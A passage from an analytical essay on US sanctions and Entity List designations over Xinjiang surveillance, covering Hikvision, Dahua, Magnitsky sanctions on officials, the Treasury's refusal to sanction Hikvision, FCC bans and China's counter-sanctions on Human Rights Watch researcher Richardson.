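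There is less evidence that she influenced the choice of companies. By June 2019 she had named only two of the eight, Hikvision and iFlytek. Rubio had discussed Hikvision and Dahua at the 2018 hearing, citing reports that they had won government surveillance contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. That August he, Smith and 14 other members of Congress asked the administration to consider financial sanctions on both companies, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs Lead Bipartisan Letter Urging Administration to Sanction Chinese Officials* (2018). IPVM was also investigating, and *Business and Human Rights* credits it with providing evidence in October 2018 that Hikvision had helped build, operate and maintain IJOP.

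That document, a chapter of the commission's 2019 annual report, contains an explicit recommendation to put Hikvision on the Entity List, but it is unlikely to have caused the decision. The commission did not issue the report until 8 January 2020, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs Release 2019 Annual Report* (2020). A typesetting stamp on the chapter is dated 4 October 2019, three days before the announcement, but the rule's docket number, 190925-0044, appears to record an earlier date, 25 September. The commission's letters of 2018 are much more likely causes.

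The Trump administration had also become more willing to use the Entity List against large Chinese technology companies. It added Huawei in May 2019, citing national security, and five Chinese supercomputing organisations in June. Richardson asked the Senate on 5 June to add companies to existing control lists, weeks after the government had used one of those lists against Huawei.

Other pressures could explain why the government acted in October. The Senate had unanimously passed a Uyghur human rights bill in September, and Chinese negotiators were about to arrive in Washington for trade talks. When The World asked Richardson whether the listings were part of the trade war, she pointed out that officials had earlier held back Magnitsky sanctions for fear of complicating the talks. She said that going ahead with a larger measure just before another round "sort of scrambles that logic". The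 move might have been a sign that human rights now mattered more, or an attempt to gain leverage.

The committee did not say in the rule whose evidence persuaded it. Judging by the public record, the government would probably have listed the Xinjiang police even if Richardson had not testified in June 2019. It is harder to say whether it would have done so without Human Rights Watch's earlier research on DNA collection. Her testimony may have added to the pressure on officials to finish a review already under way.

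### What did the listings change?

In November 2018 the Financial Times reported that Intel, Ambarella and Nvidia were selling chips to Hikvision and that Seagate was supplying data storage for its surveillance systems, according to *Business and Human Rights*. CSIS expected the loss of American chips to "meaningfully impair" some of the listed companies, at least in the short term. American suppliers would typically be unable to provide software updates either.

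The listing did not cripple Hikvision, which is still the largest company in its industry. But its size is a poor measure of how much the listing hurt it, because Hikvision might have grown faster with American parts, and its total sales include cameras for shops and homes as well as for the police. It is also unclear whether the listing led Hikvision and Dahua to exit their Xinjiang contracts five years later.

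The Associated Press found that American sales slowed starting in 2019, which is better evidence that outside pressure worked. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the Entity List, since Thermo Fisher, for example, had announced its decision on Xinjiang eight months before the designations. A continued ban on American parts matters much less to a company that has already switched to Chinese suppliers.

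American equipment also continued to reach the police, sometimes despite the rule and sometimes because the rule did not apply. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Xinjiang police had bought American DNA equipment. These purchases suggest that enforcement failed, probably because the equipment was sold through resellers. The Thermo Fisher marketing that the Associated Press found in 2025 was aimed at a market that the 2019 rule had mostly left open, since the rule named no police force outside Xinjiang.

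The procurement networks that C4ADS described in 2026 support Rubio's warning that Chinese buyers could get round restrictions on named organisations. C4ADS had earlier traced Nvidia chips to state-affiliated buyers, which also supports the warning, although those chips came under the October 2022 chip controls rather than the 2019 listings.

The listings also did not restrict American investment in the companies. In March 2019 the Financial Times reported that public pension funds for teachers in California and New York owned Hikvision shares, according to *Business and Human Rights*. The new rule did not require the funds to sell. Stopping Americans from investing in Hikvision would have required a financial measure.

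## Were the officials and companies sanctioned, and should they have been?

Richardson had been waiting for financial sanctions over Xinjiang since late 2018. The US Treasury imposed them on senior officials and the regional police in July 2020 but has not used them against Hikvision or Dahua.

### Why did the sanctions take so long?

In October 2019 Richardson told The World that her organisation had been "expecting or hoping" for Global Magnitsky sanctions "roughly last December", but that officials held back because of the trade talks with China.

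Two months later, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, Representative Brad Sherman asked the witnesses why the Trump administration had not used the sanctions on a single Chinese official. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher known for his work on the camps, said he had heard "through the grapevine" that the Treasury did not want human rights in Xinjiang to affect the negotiations, but that he had not observed this himself. His account adds little to Richardson's because both may have come from the same people.

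President Trump told Axios in June 2020 that he had held off on Treasury sanctions because he was in the middle of a trade deal.

A lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the delay in imposing sanctions. Human Rights Watch later said that the role of Zhu Hailun, a former deputy party secretary of Xinjiang, became known only through a leaked operations manual for the camps. That might explain a delay in sanctioning Zhu, but not the delay in sanctioning Chen Quanguo, the region's party secretary, whom the organisation had wanted governments to sanction since September 2018.

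### Officials, police and the Corps

On 9 July 2020 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned Chen, Zhu, the police chiefs Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun, and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* gives a separate legal ground for each. The Treasury sanctioned Chen as the leader of an organisation whose members had committed serious abuses, so it did not have to show that he had ordered any particular act. It held Zhu responsible more directly, because he had set the rules for running the camps, including one against "abnormal deaths". Wang and Huo had led the bureau while it used IJOP.

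The Treasury described IJOP less carefully than Human Rights Watch had. Citing press reports, it said the technology looked "exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance", which does not match what Human Rights Watch had found in the police app. The Treasury probably confused IJOP with separate camera systems that companies sold as able to pick out Uyghurs. The mistake barely weakens the case against the police, which rests on mass detention. In the release, the Treasury described IJOP at some length but did not name CETC or any other company that built it.

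These sanctions met much of Richardson's June 2019 request for Magnitsky sanctions on individuals, and the Treasury went beyond it by including the police force. Human Rights Watch called the decision a "crucial step" but said sanctions were "no substitute for genuine accountability". It urged other governments to follow, noting that the European Union had yet to act and that Britain's first human rights sanctions had included no Chinese officials. The Uyghur Human Rights Project had been calling for sanctions since 2018. Its director, Omer Kanat, said in the group's *At last, accountability for human rights crimes against the Uyghur people* that the decision came "at the 11th hour for Uyghurs".

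Three weeks later the Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs a large part of the region's economy, and two of its current or former officials.

On 22 March 2021, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada all sanctioned Wang Junzheng, the Corps' party secretary, and Chen Mingguo, the director of Xinjiang's police. According to Human Rights First (2021), it was the first time the four had used their human rights sanctions together. The European Union, Britain and Canada also sanctioned Zhu, Wang Mingshan and an organisation belonging to the Corps, which brought their lists closer to the American one.

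The March measures left out Chen Quanguo, the most senior official on that list. This helps explain why Richardson was still asking for joint sanctions on him in June 2021, almost a year after the United States had imposed its own. The March measures did not include any technology companies either.

The Commerce Department took more action against companies. In July 2021, a month after Richardson's testimony, it added 14 organisations to the Entity List over surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. One was Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, the CETC subsidiary that supplied IJOP. This partly met her request for scrutiny of CETC, but it did not freeze any money.

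By July 2025, the United States had imposed Global Magnitsky sanctions over Xinjiang on 12 officials, the region's police and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, according to the *U.S. Sanctions Tracker* that Peter Irwin maintains for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. The list included no surveillance companies, and its most recent additions dated from December 2023.

### The Treasury turns down a request on Hikvision

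In early May 2022, news organisations reported that the Biden administration was considering Magnitsky sanctions on Hikvision. About a month later, Dahlia Peterson, an analyst at Georgetown University, wrote in The National Interest article *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision* that officials had been seriously considering this since the Trump administration and had recently briefed allies. The Biden administration did not impose the sanctions.

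Members of Congress then tried to force a decision. Late in 2022 Senator Marco Rubio and Representative August Pfluger introduced measures that would have required a finding on Hikvision. A few months later the two leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Republican Michael McCaul and Democrat Gregory Meeks, invoked the Magnitsky Act, which lets leaders of certain committees require the president to determine within four months whether a foreign person meets the test for sanctions.

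McCaul and Meeks wrote in a March 2023 letter, quoted in Roll Call's *McCaul, Meeks trigger sanctions review for Chinese firm*, that Hikvision had a "clear track record" of enabling human rights violations in Xinjiang. They also cited a 2022 report in which the UN human rights office found that China had committed serious violations against Uyghurs. Richardson had asked for Magnitsky sanctions on companies in 2021, but McCaul and Meeks made the request to sanction Hikvision by name.

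In January 2024 McCaul told a committee hearing that the Treasury had "decided not to sanction the company", Hikvision. He called the Treasury's freedom to refuse "the weakness of the sanctions model". Representative Andy Barr complained of a "perfunctory letter" and promoted his bill, which would make the administration review Entity List companies for sanctions every year and explain its decisions on Hikvision to Congress. The Treasury did not respond to Export Compliance Daily's request for comment for *Treasury Declined Request to Sanction Hikvision, Lawmakers Say*.

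The Treasury has given no public reason for not sanctioning Hikvision. It may have found the evidence too weak, or accepted the evidence but decided that sanctions would do too much harm. The second seems more likely, because the Commerce Department had already listed Hikvision over the same conduct, though under a test that is easier to meet.

### Where do Hikvision and Dahua stand in late 2026?

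Both companies were still on the Entity List in July 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have removed either since. Neither appears to have been added to the SDN List. Hikvision has faced a narrower financial measure since June 2021, when President Biden barred Americans from investing in it. Investors such as the teachers' pension funds had until 3 June 2022 to sell their shares.

The newest restrictions come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic equipment for sale in the United States. In November 2022 it banned new models from several Chinese manufacturers, including Hikvision and Dahua, on national security grounds. AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026) reported in June that the FCC was extending the ban to more equipment.

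Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also refused new devices from any manufacturer if they contain smart components made by companies on its "covered list" of security threats (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Hikvision and Dahua are both on that list. Hikvision has argued in court that the FCC cannot withdraw authorisations it has already granted, but the judges "did not seem persuaded" (Law360, *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*).

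It is unclear whether Hikvision is leaving the American market. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026), published on 2 December, states in its summary that the company had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras there, but opens by saying that Hikvision is "not necessarily leaving".

The FCC's rules are meant to protect American networks. They do not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to police in China or to customers in other countries, so they are a poor substitute for the sanctions Richardson wanted.

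### The case for sanctioning Hikvision

Peterson first argued that the earlier sanctions were weak. She thought the measures against officials were largely symbolic, because the officials may rarely have travelled to the United States or done business there. The effects of the Entity List were also uncertain, because Hikvision and Dahua had said they could replace most American components with little loss of performance.

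Hikvision, by contrast, earned 27 percent of its revenue outside China, and an SDN listing would have put much of that at risk. Peterson wanted allies to impose sanctions at the same time. She also wanted the United States to warn other companies that they could be sanctioned next, because Dahua, Huawei, SenseTime and others could take over Hikvision's work in Xinjiang.

Jon Bateman (2022), a technology researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* that sanctioning the company would be too large a step, although he wrote that it "arguably has the worst human rights record" of any well-known Chinese technology company. In March 2022 only about 3 percent of the names on the SDN List were Chinese. None of these was a global technology brand, and most were listed for dealing with other sanctioned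 countries.

Bateman expected Beijing to retaliate, perhaps by freezing a large American company's assets in China. He expected American politicians to demand more sanctions in return and to ask why Dahua, iFlytek or SenseTime had not been sanctioned. Businesses and governments that did not know how many more companies would be sanctioned might start cutting ties between the American and Chinese technology industries on their own, faster than Washington wanted.

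Peterson and Bateman disagreed mainly about the threat of further listings, which she thought was necessary and he thought was the greatest danger. Her point about substitutes is hard to refute, because if the United States sanctioned only Hikvision, the police could replace it with Dahua. But a credible threat against all the likely substitutes would cause much of the escalation he feared.

### What would happen to Hikvision's customers?

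Hikvision sells in more than 180 countries, and Peterson counted over 4.8 million internet addresses using its equipment. Bateman warned that anyone who paid Hikvision through the dollar system could face civil or criminal penalties, and that web hosts might drop the company. A school in Brazil could be unable to buy spare parts or get security updates for cameras it had bought legally.

Peterson acknowledged the "logistical headaches" of replacing so much equipment. She expected the FCC's ban to help, but it would only do so in the United States.

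The Treasury could have reduced this harm by issuing a general licence, which permits certain dealings with a sanctioned company. Customers could have kept their existing cameras running for a few years while they looked for other suppliers. The Treasury could instead have sanctioned only the local subsidiaries that held Hikvision's Xinjiang contracts. Sanctions on a subsidiary do not automatically extend to its parent, so foreign customers would have noticed little. But this option would have put less pressure on Hikvision, and it lost most of its purpose when the company left those contracts in 2024.

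Bateman also doubted that an SDN listing would change China's policies in Xinjiang. He preferred tighter export controls, especially on products such as business software that need continuing support from the supplier. He wrote that these controls had some chance of making a difference if other countries joined in, and that "more realistically, they can limit American moral complicity". The same reasoning could justify stopping American banks from handling Hikvision's money, even if this had no effect on policing in Xinjiang.

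The published case for sanctions is therefore stronger on Hikvision's conduct than on what sanctions would achieve. Peterson did not say what Hikvision would have to do to get off the list, and without such terms the company would have had less reason to change.

### China sanctions Richardson

China adopted its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law on 10 June 2021. The following month it used the law to sanction seven American individuals and organisations, including Richardson. She found out when a colleague shared the announcement by Xinhua, the state news agency. She told IPVM that nobody had sent her a notice or an explanation.

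The law allows the government to freeze a person's property in mainland China, ban dealings with them and keep them out of the country. The government can do the same to their spouse and immediate family. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the sanctions "reciprocal countermeasures" and "lawful and reasonable". He said the law covered people directly or indirectly involved in drafting, deciding on or carrying out discriminatory measures against China. He did not say what Richardson had done, and the foreign ministry did not answer IPVM's question about why it had chosen her. The wording is so broad that testifying to Congress might have been enough for the law to cover her.

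Richardson said Beijing wanted to "lash out at critics" and was acting for "an audience of one", meaning Xi Jinping. She rejected the comparison with American sanctions, saying that Magnitsky sanctions punished conduct defined in law and were "imposed based on credible evidence". Human Rights Watch said it would carry on as before.

Her distinction holds up well for the July 2020 sanctions, because the Treasury published its reasons for each of the four officials. It is less reassuring about the sanctions process in general, because the Treasury can freeze someone's assets without first proving its case in court, and the target can only challenge the decision afterwards.

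China has since widened its powers with rules that took effect in March 2025. They allow the government to seize intellectual property as a countermeasure and to restrict cooperation in fields including science and technology. Michael Caster (2025) wrote in *China’s Anti-Sanctions Rules Raise Human Rights Risks for Global Tech Firms* that China might treat a foreign company's refusal to supply a sanctioned Chinese firm as helping to carry out sanctions. A company like Thermo Fisher could then face penalties in China for a decision that campaigners in the United States had demanded. The rules make Bateman's warning about retaliation more plausible than it was in 2022.

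### Are such sanctions legal?

Alena Douhan, the UN's independent expert on unilateral sanctions, thinks most such sanctions are unlawful. She visited China for 12 days in May 2024 at the government's invitation, stopping in four places in Xinjiang. In *Visit to China*, Douhan (2024) argued that a country may impose sanctions without the UN Security Council's approval only if they break none of its international obligations or are a proportionate response to another state's breach of international law. She concluded that the sanctions on China met neither condition and called on governments to lift them.

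She objected to Magnitsky sanctions in particular because they extend a country's jurisdiction abroad and often deny people a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. Chinese companies told her that getting off the American lists was slow, complicated and expensive. Only a handful had gone to court, and their cases had been pending for years.

Caster, of the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, called Douhan's visit "highly questionable". He said that targeted sanctions were widely recognised as a legitimate way to hold people accountable, and that China had recast them as a violation of its own rights. He made these comments in passing, in an article about something else, and did not address her legal argument.

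More seriously, Douhan's report refers to "allegations" of human rights violations in Xinjiang without examining them, although whether sanctions are proportionate depends on what they respond to. Much of her evidence of harm came from Chinese officials and from companies that wanted the sanctions lifted. Her concern about fair procedure does not depend on that evidence and applies equally to guilty officials.

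Douhan was much less critical of China's own sanctions, writing that its legislation "mostly conforms" to international law. But she advised Beijing to use countermeasures only against people whose actions it could attribute to a foreign government, and to review its listings of academics and NGO staff on that basis. China would find it hard to justify sanctioning Richardson by that standard, because she worked for a private organisation that often criticised the US government.

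### Did sanctions change anything in Xinjiang?

There is little evidence that the sanctions changed Beijing's behavior. Peterson, who wanted more sanctions, wrote in 2022 that earlier measures had "not moved the needle" and that the police and the Corps continued to run the camps unimpeded. Bateman, who opposed sanctioning Hikvision, also noted that Beijing had kept to its policies despite international outrage.

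Changes in the camps would be hard to attribute to sanctions, because Chinese officials claimed in December 2019, seven months before the Treasury acted, that detainees had "graduated". Richardson told the House that month that those people were clearly not free. Others had gone from camps into prisons. Ferkat Jawdat, a Uyghur American who testified beside her, said the authorities had sentenced his aunt and uncle to seven and eight years. Counting only the people in camps would therefore make the situation look better than it was.

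Sanctions did have economic costs. People in Xinjiang told Douhan that the listing of the Corps, which reportedly manages tens of thousands of enterprises, had hurt the whole region's economy. Some companies there and elsewhere in China said they had cut more than half their staff after losing foreign markets. Many of these losses came from import bans and foreign companies' caution, and Douhan did not separate them from the effects of Magnitsky sanctions. She also did not report that the losses had changed how officials treated Uyghurs.

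The best candidate for a change in conduct came in December 2024, when Hikvision and Dahua left their Xinjiang contracts. According to Peterson, some of Hikvision's contracts were due to run until as late as 2040, so it left those early. But this happened almost a year after McCaul disclosed the Treasury's refusal, when the threat of an SDN listing had faded. Pressure from investors, foreign customers and other American restrictions may have mattered more. The companies' exit also does not show that the police stopped using their cameras.
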